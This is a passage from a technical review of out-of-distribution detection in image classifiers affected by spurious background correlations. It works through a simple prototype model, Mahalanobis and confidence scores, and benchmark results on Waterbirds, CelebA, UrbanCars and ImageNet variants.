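With a = 1 and s = 1.5, the ranking is wrong when r exceeds about 0.56, and minority birds are mislabeled when r exceeds about 0.72.

| r | Majority bird | Minority bird | Empty lake | Minority bird's nearest prototype |
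|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 | own class |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.56 | own class |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 1.04 | other class |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 1.00 | other class |

The row for r = 0.6 is the most worrying in practice because checking classification accuracy, even group by group, would not reveal the problem. The classifier labels every known bird correctly, including the minority ones, but the detector already scores the lake as more familiar than a waterbird on land.

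The strength of the spurious feature matters as much as its frequency. If s = a, the ranking is wrong above r = 0.625, and minority samples never get the wrong label. If s is at most half of a, the ranking stays right however imbalanced the training set is. So the model doesn't imply that every background correlation ruins detection, and a weak cue present in 99% of a class can do less damage than a strong one present in 70%.

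Whether real embeddings satisfy these conditions has to be tested. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the second condition for nearly the same model, with a = 1 and some extra noise coordinates, and uses it to help repair biased classifiers. Where the condition holds, the samples nearer to the other class's mean are exactly the minority group, so they can be found without labeling the backgrounds. On Waterbirds, groups found with this rule helped raise accuracy on the worst-served group from 72.6% to 91.1%, while randomly chosen samples used in their place raised it only to 74.0%. This suggests that the rule picks out many real minority birds, at least in embeddings from a network trained on Waterbirds itself.

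The same two quantities also affect trained classifiers. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated data with noisy core and spurious features, varying the share of majority samples and how informative the spurious features were relative to the core ones. Larger models had higher error on the worst-performing group only when both quantities were high. The parallel is loose because a classifier doesn't take averages the way a prototype does, but it makes the two-axis model's behavior less likely to be an artifact of how the model was built.

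### Minority groups too small for FPR@95 to register

FPR@95 was 100% at r = 0.9 because the threshold had to admit some of the minority birds. When r is 0.96, with the same mix among the known test inputs, it no longer has to. The majority birds are now 0.12 from their prototypes and make up 96% of the known inputs, so a threshold of 0.12 meets the 95% target. This threshold rejects the lake, which is at 1.01, and FPR@95 drops to 0%.

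The detector also rejects all the minority birds, the waterbirds on land, which score 2.00. The bias has become stronger, but the detector's headline figure has gone from the worst possible value to the best. AUROC also improves, from 90% to 96%. Because the model has no noise, majority birds always score higher than the lake and minority birds always score lower, so AUROC equals the majority share of the known test inputs.

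The detector's measured performance depends on the mix of groups among the known test inputs. If the groups are equal in size, as they nearly are within each class of the Waterbirds test set, the same detector has an FPR@95 of 100% and an AUROC of 50%. Reporting the share of known inputs accepted in each group would reveal the problem with either mix.

### Displacement along a third axis

An image of a boat on a lake, unlike one of an empty lake, shows a hull and perhaps a mast, which no bird has. Suppose the backbone encodes such features on a third coordinate, where all the known birds, and hence both prototypes, have the value 0. If the boat image has the value t on that coordinate, its embedding is (0, 1.5, t) and its squared distance to the waterbird prototype is 1.09 + t².

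At r = 0.9, a minority bird has a squared distance of 4.09, so the boat looks less familiar than every known bird once t exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73. A detector can then accept all the birds and still reject the boat, even though the prototype is as biased as before. In general, the boat's displacement t is large enough when t² exceeds the smaller of 4ms² − a² and 3a². The required t is therefore never more than √3 times the core value, however strong the spurious feature is.

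A photograph of a house number contains neither a bird nor a familiar background, so its embedding might be (0, 0, t). It needs a displacement of 1.28 to be farther out than the minority birds, while the boat needs 1.73. An unknown object that shares a background with a class can still be detected, but it needs a larger displacement.

The argument requires the backbone's embeddings to have a third axis. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier only on known classes does not reward it for learning what sets unknown ones apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A backbone pretrained on many kinds of objects seems more likely to record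 a hull or a mast, but this is not guaranteed. Li, Lu and colleagues also took networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier directly to their embeddings of known and unknown images. Even that classifier could not cleanly separate the harder unknown collections from the known images.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023) argue in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if the embeddings contain all the core information needed to tell known from unknown, a detector with a perfect estimate of the density of known embeddings would catch spurious OOD inputs. This holds even if the embeddings also encode the background.

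The two-axis model is consistent with this argument. At any r below 1, a detector that measures distance to the nearest stored training image gives every known bird a distance of 0 and the empty lake a distance of 1. The embeddings therefore contain the information needed to separate them, but averaging loses it. Storing a separate prototype for each of the four groups would restore it, which is the idea behind methods that split class prototypes.

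Real density estimates are imperfect, and Zhang and Ranganath expect more errors when known and unknown inputs differ in only a few of many dimensions. The detector must then model those few dimensions accurately without knowing in advance which they are.

### Mahalanobis distance in the same model

To apply Mahalanobis distance to the model, add independent noise with variance 0.04 to both coordinates. Within a class, the variance along the core axis is then just the noise, 0.04. Along the spurious axis, the two groups of a class lie far apart and contribute a variance of their own:

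s²(1 − m²) + 0.04

At r = 0.9, the variance along the background axis is 2.25 × 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.85, about 21 times the variance along the core axis. The detector therefore gives differences in background much less weight than differences in the bird. A minority bird has a squared distance of 2.7² / 0.85 = 8.6 from its own prototype, while the lake has 1² / 0.04 + 0.3² / 0.85 = 25.1. The lake is now correctly ranked as farther away than the minority bird, whereas plain distance ranked it as closer.

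Nobody told the detector which axis was spurious. The minority samples did so indirectly, by stretching the class along the background direction. As they become rarer, the stretch disappears:

| r | Variance on spurious axis | Majority bird | Minority bird | Empty lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 25.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 68.3 | 25.0 |

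(The last three columns give squared distances at the centre of each group. Noise scatters individual images around those values.)

The order reverses at about r = 0.97. At that point the minority is less than 5% of each class, so FPR@95 would not reflect the reversal if the known test inputs have the same mix.

The advantage also depends on how tightly birds of one class cluster along the core axis. If the noise variance at r = 0.9 were above 0.13 instead of 0.04, the lake would again look more familiar than the minority birds. A wide spread on the axes that encode "waterbird" is quite plausible, since the dataset counts both pelicans and mallards as waterbirds.

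In tests on real embeddings, Zhang and Ranganath found that Mahalanobis distance performed fairly steadily on spurious OOD inputs as r rose from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas softmax confidence got worse. That stability is consistent with the table. But in the model the detector also performs very well over this range, and in their tests it performed poorly, sometimes worse than softmax confidence on Waterbirds. They attribute this to background information that remains in the embeddings whatever the correlation rate.

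The number of coordinates may explain part of the gap. Suppose that all but two of the 2,048 coordinates in a ResNet-50 embedding contain only noise, independent and correctly scaled. Each of the other 2,046 adds about 1 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance of every input, known or unknown, and their sum varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 64. The lake's squared distance exceeds that of the minority birds by 16.5, which is small compared with this variation, so the AUROC between the two would be only about 57%.

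This is only a rough guide, because real coordinates are neither independent nor pure noise. But Li, Lu and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. When they kept only the most useful directions in the embeddings, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They had to look at the unknown images to choose those directions, and in their example the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

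### High confidence from an invariant classifier

Confidence scores do no better than distance in the two-axis model. When r = 0.9 and confidence is a softmax over negative squared distances, the classifier labels the empty lake a waterbird with 99.9% confidence and the waterbird on land a landbird with 96% confidence. Ming and colleagues prove that training a classifier on data from several places and keeping only the features that work in all of them may not prevent such errors.

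Their theorem uses a Gaussian model that comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label y is +1 or −1, with P(y = 1) = η, and each input has two sets of features:

z_inv ~ N(y·μ_inv, σ_inv² I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The invariant features z_inv have the same distribution in every environment. The environmental features z_e have a mean μ_e and a variance σ_e² that change between environments. Waterbirds and landbirds from the same environment have different average backgrounds (μ_e and −μ_e), so an environment in this model is easier to picture as a source of photographs, such as one nature reserve, than as a single backdrop.

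An invariant classifier, in the sense of the theorem, is one whose weights are optimal in every environment at once. Using z_inv alone is one way to achieve this. The trouble is that there can be another. Ming and colleagues look for a direction p, of length 1, along which the background is equally informative everywhere:

pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β for every environment e

Suppose the environmental features have two coordinates, the noise variance is 1, and waterbirds have an average background of (2, 1) in the first reserve and (1, 2) in the second. Along the diagonal direction p = (0.71, 0.71), both averages are 2.12. A classifier that combines z_inv with the background's position along this diagonal has the same optimal weights in both reserves, so a test of invariance can't detect that it uses the background. Adding a third reserve with an average of (1, 1) would let the test detect this, because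 the average along the diagonal there is only 1.41, and no other direction gives all three reserves the same average.

With E environments and d_e environmental dimensions, such a direction exists whenever E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect d_e to be much larger than E for complex data such as images. They studied invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning an embedding on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. In the linear case, this method recovers the classifier that uses only core features when E > d_e, but otherwise relies on environmental features. Their analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so more photographs from the same few reserves would not solve the problem.

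The theorem then considers a spurious OOD input whose core features are z_out. It assumes that z_out is orthogonal to μ_inv, which means that the unknown object gives no evidence for either class. The classifier's probability is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[2β·pᵀz_e + log(η / (1 − η))]))

Only the background and the class frequencies appear in it. The probability reaches any chosen value c between 0 and 1 when

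pᵀz_e = (1 / 2β) · log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))]

An OOD input with none of the known classes' features can therefore receive arbitrarily high confidence. A classifier that used only z_inv would give the same input a probability of 50% if the classes were equally common, so a confidence threshold would catch it.

The theorem guarantees only that such inputs exist. How common they are depends on the strength of the spurious feature, as in the two-axis model. In the example with two reserves, β is 2.12. By the formula, with equally common classes, an empty lake then needs a value of only 1.08 along the diagonal to reach 99% confidence. The average waterbird background has a value of 2.12, so an ordinary lake reaches 99.99%. If β were 0.5, the average waterbird background would have a value of 0.5 and reach 62% confidence. Reaching 99% would take a value of 4.6, about four standard deviations above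 that average.

Ming and colleagues also trained networks with five methods meant to make classifiers robust across environments or groups. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, ordinary training gave an FPR@95 of 74.2% for spurious OOD inputs, and the five methods gave 70.8% to 73.8%. The standard deviations across four runs were between 11 and 16 points, so the differences mean little. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't establish that the networks had found a direction like p, because robust training might also fail for other reasons, such as poor tuning.

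All of this concerns confidence, and it doesn't carry over to distances. The core features z_out are equally unlikely under both classes, so they cancel out of the probability but not out of a distance. Measured from the mean of class +1 within one environment, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the OOD input is

(‖z_out‖² + ‖μ_inv‖²) / σ_inv² + (pᵀz_e − βσ_e²)² / σ_e²

The term ‖z_out‖² is the squared distance along the third axis. If a boat's unfamiliar features put it 10 standard deviations out along that axis, the classifier's confidence would stay at 99.99%, but the boat's squared distance from the waterbird mean would grow by 100. The last term also grows without limit as pᵀz_e increases, so inputs with the most extreme confidence lie far from both class means, and a distance-based detector would reject them.

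## How much detection suffers in tests

In the two-axis model, detection gets worse as r rises because birds on the wrong background look less familiar and the empty lake looks more familiar. To measure the effect in real networks, Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on Waterbirds, four at each of three correlation rates, and scored inputs by energy. The table gives average FPR@95 and AUROC, in that order, as percentages.

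| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land and water scenes (spurious) | 59.9 / 88.5 | 74.2 / 81.0 | 74.4 / 79.8 |
| iSUN scene photographs | 19.7 / 91.9 | 43.2 / 91.8 | 57.4 / 82.5 |
| LSUN scene photographs | 22.6 / 90.8 | 43.3 / 90.1 | 52.7 / 84.6 |
| House numbers | 15.3 / 95.7 | 25.5 / 95.6 | 43.9 / 93.3 |

Even with no correlation (r = 0.5), the detector accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes, presumably because the known images contain similar scenes. This accounts for most of the error at r = 0.9. The increase of 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 is also hard to separate from noise. It is less than twice its standard error, as the standard deviation across the four runs was 12.4 points at r = 0.5 and 12.5 at r = 0.9. The error rate barely changed between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9.

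The correlation harmed detection more for non-spurious inputs, whose average FPR@95 rose from 19% to 51%. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, FPR@95 on the iSUN photographs more than doubled while AUROC stayed at 92%, and results on the other two collections were similar. The most likely cause is that the scores of a small share of known images fell, which lowered the threshold. These were probably waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, although the paper doesn't break the scores down by group. If so, part of the apparent failure to reject unknown objects is due to low scores on known images.

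The classifier's labels followed the background too. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. The scenes contained only background, so even a weak reliance on it would decide the label. The percentages therefore show that the background affects the classifier's output, but not that it outweighs the bird when there is one.

### Coloured digits and grey hair

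The clearest evidence that the correlation itself harms detection comes from ColorMNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. A zero appears on red or purple with probability r each, and a one appears on green or pink with the same probabilities. With four colours, r = 0.25 means no link between digit and colour, and r = 0.45 puts 90% of the digits on one of their two usual colours. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours, so they contain an unknown object, unlike the empty scenes.

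FPR@95 on these inputs rose from 5.4% at r = 0.25 to 13.5% at r = 0.35 and 30.5% at r = 0.45. This 25-point increase is well outside the variation between runs. Accuracy on zeros and ones barely changed, from 99.98% to 99.97%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. However, these are toy images in which one flat colour fills most of the picture.

The third dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity portraits classified as grey hair or other hair. Ming and colleagues used bald men as the spurious OOD inputs because they share a gender with most of the grey-haired people but have no hair to classify. The detector accepted 71.3% of them at r ≈ 0.8, compared with 6% to 19% of the images in the non-spurious collections. Reducing r to 0.7 lowered the acceptance rate to 70.2%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs, and a lower r would have left too few training images.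 These results show that bald men are hard to reject, but they provide little evidence about whether the correlation is the reason.

The classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. It may have relied on gender. It may also have relied on age, which is visible in a face, because bald men and grey-haired people both tend to be older than average. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

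A plot of the embeddings places the bald men between the two classes, overlapping both in part, much as the empty lake lies halfway along the core axis of the two-axis model. However, the men and women within each class were well mixed in the plot, so it does not show a separate direction for gender. (A flat plot of many coordinates can easily hide one.)

### Distance scores on the same networks

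All the results so far use energy, which depends only on the logits. Ming and colleagues also compared energy with four other scores on each dataset. Two of these, Mahalanobis distance and a score based on Gram matrices, use the network's internal features. Gram matrices record how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together in the network's layers, and the score is low for inputs whose values fall outside the range found in training. ODIN, another of the four, is a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it. The table gives FPR@95 on spurious and then on non-spurious OOD inputs.

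| Score | ColorMNIST, r = 0.45 | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
| ODIN | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 15.0 / 0.04 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram matrices | 4.3 / 0.05 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

On Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 0.8% of the non-spurious inputs (house numbers and indoor scenes) and 69.4% of the spurious ones. Compared with softmax confidence, it removed nearly all of the error on non-spurious inputs but lowered the error rate on spurious inputs by only five percentage points. Testing only on non-spurious inputs would have made the problem appear solved.

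In Ming and colleagues' results, Gram matrices detect spurious inputs better than Mahalanobis distance on two of the three datasets, although the paper describes the improvement on these inputs as most pronounced with Mahalanobis distance. Gram matrices had an FPR@95 of 4.3% on ColorMNIST, compared with 15.0% for Mahalanobis distance, and 58.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.4%. On CelebA, however, Gram matrices had an AUROC of only 68.6%, about the same as softmax confidence, while Mahalanobis distance had 83.1%. Energy had the lowest FPR@95 on CelebA, so no simple ranking of these scores holds across all three datasets. Gram matrices may fail on portraits because a bald man and a grey-haired man share nearly all their textures, but nobody tested that explanation.

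### Five benchmarks from 2025

Three datasets with two classes each provide only limited evidence. Zohrabi and colleagues compared existing detectors more widely, on datasets with two to 100 known classes. In their main tests, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 without further training, whereas Ming and colleagues had trained their networks on the known classes. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, even for Waterbirds.

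- **Waterbirds** is the dataset described earlier, at r = 0.9. The spurious OOD inputs are again land and water scenes without birds.
- **CelebA** has blond and non-blond hair as its classes here, instead of grey and other hair. At r = 0.9 the training set has 2,474 blond women and 2,468 non-blond men, but only 310 non-blond women and 296 blond men. Bald men again serve as the spurious OOD inputs.
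- **UrbanCars** contains two types of car, urban and country, each with two irrelevant cues. Its makers pasted a car onto a city or country scene and placed a second object, typical of the city or the country, to the right of the car. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images. Of the 3,996 country cars, 3,606 have both country cues, 380 have one and only 10 have neither. The spurious OOD inputs show a scene and a second object but no car. A version with the scene alone turned out to be easier.
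- **Animals MetaCoCo** consists of 31,625 real photographs of 26 kinds of animal against eight types of background, such as grass, snow or water. In each round, two kinds of animal serve as the unknown classes and the other 24 are known. A held-out cat on grass is a spurious OOD input because many of the known animals also appear on grass.
- **Spurious ImageNet** takes 100 classes from ImageNet for which classifiers are known to rely on harmful cues. The OOD inputs are real photographs that show the cue without the object. For example, classifiers label a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

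Most cues in Spurious ImageNet belong to a single class, such as the feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. A few occur in several classes but push the classifier towards one. Jets of water, for example, appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats but favour "fireboat". The distinction matters for prototypes because the waterbirds-on-land problem comes from two classes sharing two backgrounds in unequal proportions, and Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that most of Spurious ImageNet does not have this structure.

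### Existing detectors on the five benchmarks

The table shows AUROC in per cent for two confidence-type and four distance-based scores. The last column averages results on house numbers and two collections of scene photographs, with each of the five datasets used in turn as the known data.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average | Non-spurious average |
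|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 | 80.8 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 61.3 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 | 99.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| KNN | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 100.0 |
| SHE | 88.3 | 42.7 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 83.0 | 68.4 | 97.4 |

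SHE compares a new input with stored templates, usually one average per class, so of the six it is closest to a detector with a single prototype per class.

KNN was the best existing detector on average. It accepted only 0.1% of non-spurious inputs, but on spurious inputs its average FPR@95 was 58.4% and its average AUROC was 80.3%. Its error rate varied widely across the spurious tests. KNN accepted 4.8% of the empty scenes in the Waterbirds test, 42.5% of the carless pictures in UrbanCars, 70.4% of the images in Spurious ImageNet, 79.9% of the held-out animals and 94.4% of the bald men.

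Softmax confidence and energy both did worse than chance on CelebA and UrbanCars. Softmax confidence scored 38.5% on UrbanCars, so reversing its sign would have improved detection.

Distance had a large advantage on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which have two classes each, but not on the datasets with many classes. Mahalanobis distance fell from 90.2% on Waterbirds to 58.4% on Spurious ImageNet, while softmax confidence rose from 62.3% to 83.1%. The way softmax confidence is calculated explains at least part of its rise. With two classes, it depends on a single difference between logits, so the detector reduces the 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding to one. With 100 classes, it depends on 99 such differences.

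Relative Mahalanobis distance loses information in the same way. It starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, M_c, and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian cloud fitted to all the known images, M_0:

S(x) = −min_c [M_c(x) − M_0(x)]

The subtraction is meant to remove variation unrelated to the classes. With two classes, the covariance matrices used for M_c and M_0 differ only by the spread between the two class means, so the score depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, the one a simple linear classifier would use to separate the classes. In the model with a third axis, a boat's hull and mast would drop out of the score. This fits the results, in which relative Mahalanobis distance did about as badly as softmax confidence on all three two-class datasets but reached 81.9% with 24 known classes, 19 points above ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

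The poor result of ordinary Mahalanobis distance on Spurious ImageNet needs a different explanation, and the backbone seems to account for much of it. When Zohrabi and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a small DINOv2, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on that benchmark rose from 58.4% to 83.7%. With ViT-S, a small transformer, it was 83.9%. They suggest that estimating covariances makes the method prone to overfitting. The number of coordinates can't fully explain the poor result, though, because ResNet-34 has a quarter as many as ResNet-50 and scored even lower, at 54.8%.

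The backbone also changes which distance-based detector performs best, though their advantage over softmax confidence is fairly general. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Mahalanobis distance beat KNN with DINOv2 (83.1% against 79.7%) and with ViT-S (82.9% against 80.3%). But across all ten backbones, KNN averaged 80.7%, SHE 77.1%, Mahalanobis distance 76.9% and softmax confidence 66.1%. Zohrabi and colleagues call KNN highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters, although k mattered little on the standard benchmarks.

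No existing detector led on most of the five datasets with ResNet-50. KNN was best on Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance on CelebA and UrbanCars, and relative Mahalanobis distance on Animals MetaCoCo. GradNorm, which scores an input by the gradient it produces in the network, was best on Spurious ImageNet, with 85.2%. These rankings are of little help in choosing a detector for a new task when there are no spurious OOD examples to test it on.

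The comparison does not include prototype-trained backbones such as those of CIDER and PALM. As a rough substitute for PALM, Zohrabi and colleagues grouped the embeddings of each class into several clusters and used the cluster centres as prototypes. This reproduces PALM's multiple prototypes but not its main component, which is retraining the backbone. It is unclear whether training for compact classes would help here. It could draw birds on the wrong background closer to the rest of their class, but it could also make the backbone rely even more on the background, which is an easy cue to the correct prototype for 90% of the birds.

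### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

The Waterbirds results may overstate how well detectors work. The known images are all composites, while the empty scenes are unedited photographs. Pasting can leave sharp edges and mismatched lighting, and a detector might use these traces to tell known from unknown. In UrbanCars, the unknown images also contain a pasted object, and KNN's FPR@95 is nine times as high as on Waterbirds. This is consistent with detectors using pasting traces, but Mahalanobis distance has a lower FPR@95 on UrbanCars (39.0%) than on Waterbirds (49.2%). Testing on empty scenes that had been cut and pasted in the same way would show whether the traces explain the Waterbirds results.

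Waterbirds also tests only for a missing object. In Animals MetaCoCo, the unknown pictures contain a full-sized animal, which is closer to the case of a boat on a lake, and KNN accepted most of them. But the correlations in that dataset are weak. By the published counts, only two of the 26 kinds of animal have more than half of their photographs on one type of background: dolphins (77% in water) and rabbits (52% on grass). Many of the animals also look alike. If wolves are held out while dogs and foxes are known, the detector may accept a wolf because of its ears and muzzle, whatever the background. The benchmark is realistic, but its scores combine the effect of spurious background correlations with that of similar-looking animals.

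The reported uncertainty is also inconsistent. Zohrabi and colleagues print the ResNet-50 results for Animals MetaCoCo twice, with the same averages but with standard deviations in FPR@95 that differ by a factor of about ten. KNN's average of 79.9%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 10.9 points in one place and 1.1 in the other. Many of the differences between detectors would be meaningful if the smaller standard deviations were correct, but most would be noise if the larger ones were.

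CelebA has the most serious problems. Zohrabi and colleagues themselves point to errors in its labels. Its definition of an unknown input is also questionable, because "non-blond" is a negative category. A bald man does not have blond hair, so accepting him as non-blond is a mistake only by a convention that a detector may not be able to learn from the training data. The same problem applies to "other than grey" in the earlier version of the task. Bald men are also the only spurious OOD inputs, so the benchmark does not test the cues associated with women.

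The near-chance results on CelebA could mean that shared gender makes every detector fail, or that the detection task is badly posed. Some results hint at the second explanation. KNN did better on CelebA when Zohrabi and colleagues gave it fewer training images at the same correlation rate. Changing the backbone did not help. Even with DINOv2, a strong backbone on the other datasets, KNN's AUROC on bald men was 43.4%. Leaving CelebA out would raise KNN's average with ResNet-50 from 80.3% to 86.7%.

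Softmax confidence beat KNN by almost six points on Spurious ImageNet, even though the dataset is biased toward images that classifiers consistently mislabel, which should put confidence scores at a disadvantage. The backbone may explain this result. If the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, as is usual, it had already learned these 100 classes, but not the classes in the waterbird and urban car tests.

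Published results for the same method on the same dataset can also differ widely. Zohrabi and colleagues collected figures from three papers that tested MCM, which uses class names as prototypes, on Waterbirds. Its AUROC was 98.4%, 93.3% and 90.3%, and its FPR@95 ranged from 5.9% to 25.7%. All three papers used the same CLIP network, and MCM doesn't learn from the Waterbirds training set, so the differences must come from things like the choice of test images, the wording of the class names or the temperature. A gap of a few points between detectors from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

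The mix of groups among the known test images is one such choice, and it can change what a result means. Neither Ming and colleagues nor Zohrabi and colleagues report this mix, and the latter give group counts only for the training sets. In the standard Waterbirds test set, half the birds are on the wrong background for their class. If KNN's FPR@95 of 4.8% comes from that set, the detector accepted at least 90% of those birds while rejecting about 95% of the empty scenes, which is an excellent result. If the known test images had the same 90:10 mix as the training images, the detector could have reached the same 4.8% while rejecting half the birds on the wrong background.

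## Known classes in unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a bird detector's threshold accepts 95% of known images, and 10% of known images show a bird on a background that is unusual for its class. In the worst case, the 5% of images rejected all come from that 10%, so the detector rejects half of the images with unusual backgrounds.

Now the operators move the cameras to a region where 90% of the known birds appear on the unusual background. The rejection rate for each background stays the same, so the detector still rejects half of this group, but that half is now 45% of all known birds.

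Let q be the minority's share when the operators set the threshold and q′ its share in use. If all rejections fall on the minority and q is at least 5%, the detector rejects 0.05 × q′/q of the known inputs. For Waterbirds, where the minority groups make up 5% of the original training set and half of the test set, the worst case is about 50%. If only half of the rejections fall on the minority when the threshold is set, and the minority's share then rises from 10% to 90%, the rejection rate rises from 5% to 23%. If the detector rejects every group at the same rate, the overall rate stays at 5%.

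The operators would notice the rejection rate jump to 45%, but they could easily misread it. The rate would be the same if the known birds were in their old mix and 42% of the inputs were unknown objects, all correctly rejected. Someone has to look at the rejected images to tell the two cases apart. To accept 95% of known birds in the new mix, the detector would need a lower threshold that accepts at least 94% of the minority birds, and a threshold that low may also accept most images of empty lakes.

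### Familiar contexts and new ones

A new mix of familiar contexts is easier to handle than an unfamiliar context. The training data contain at least a few waterbirds on land, and a detector can store those images or give them their own prototype. It can't do this for a waterbird in a car park, because the training data contain no suitable images.

Distance also doesn't indicate why an input is far from a prototype. If the backbone encodes tarmac along a direction that no training image uses, the tarmac moves the bird away from its prototype just as a mast moves a boat away. A threshold strict enough to reject the boat may then reject the bird. Apart from training on more contexts, the main hope is a backbone that encodes little about tarmac and a lot about masts.

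### Full-spectrum detection

Standard benchmarks rarely penalise a detector for rejecting a known class in unfamiliar conditions, such as a bird in a car park, because they leave such inputs out. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) added them in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In a full-spectrum test, known classes with a covariate shift count as in-distribution, and the detector must separate both these and ordinary known inputs from unknown classes.

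One benchmark uses a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The known test images are 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection and 26,032 house numbers. House numbers were unknown inputs in the Waterbirds tests, but they count as known here because they are digits, though in an unfamiliar style. The unknown images include FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

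All four older detectors separated clothing images from the known test images with an AUROC above 99% when the known images came only from MNIST. When the known images also included non-MNIST digits, AUROC fell to 60.4% for Mahalanobis distance, 39.7% for softmax confidence and 37.6% for energy.

Those figures also depend on the mix of known test images. The shifted digits make up 78% of these images, and the AUROC for a mixture of known groups is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by size. If the detectors did as well on MNIST as before, the AUROC for the shifted digits was about 49% with Mahalanobis distance, roughly chance, and about 20% with energy, which means energy usually scored a clothing image as more familiar than a house number.

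Yang and colleagues also show that a detector may do well on a standard test without using the features that the network learned for telling digits apart. They fitted a probability model to the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect visual style. In the standard test, this model had an AUROC of 99.9% on the clothing images. When shifted digits were included, its AUROC averaged 70.3% on the two sets of unknown images closest to MNIST.

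Their own detector, SEM, subtracts the style from the score:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here p(x) is the density of the final embedding and p(x_n) is the density of the style statistics. SEM raised the average AUROC on those two sets from 69.8% for Mahalanobis distance to 88.5%. However, in the standard test it scored 77.3% on texture photographs, where the older detectors exceeded 99%. The subtraction also assumes that style and class are independent, which is false when class correlates with background. First-layer statistics might capture that a lake is blue, but probably not that it is a lake.

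### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to ImageNet's thousand classes in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They added three sets of shifted images of known classes: photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, at five severities; renderings in other styles; and newly collected ordinary photographs. With these images added, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC in per cent with and without them.

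| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 → 60.8 | 85.2 → 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 → 62.7 | 90.3 → 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 → 61.2 | 90.9 → 83.0 |

SHE, which stores one template per class, dropped somewhat less than softmax confidence, but its near-OOD result is still poor. Mahalanobis distance could not drop much because its near-OOD AUROC was already close to chance in the standard test, at 55.4%. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

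Training on altered images helped SHE in particular. AugMix, which blends each training image with distorted copies of itself, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% but left its far-OOD AUROC at 83%. The distortions resemble some of the corruptions in the test, which may account for part of the gain. AugMix does not put birds in front of new backgrounds, so there is less reason to expect it to help with a bird in a car park.

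Whether a detector should accept every shifted image is debatable. Adding the shifted images lowered the classifier's accuracy on known classes from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the classifier would have mislabeled many of the accepted images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes new-class detection, where all shifted images of known classes count as ID, from failure detection, where only the correctly classified ones do because rejecting a misclassified image prevents an error.

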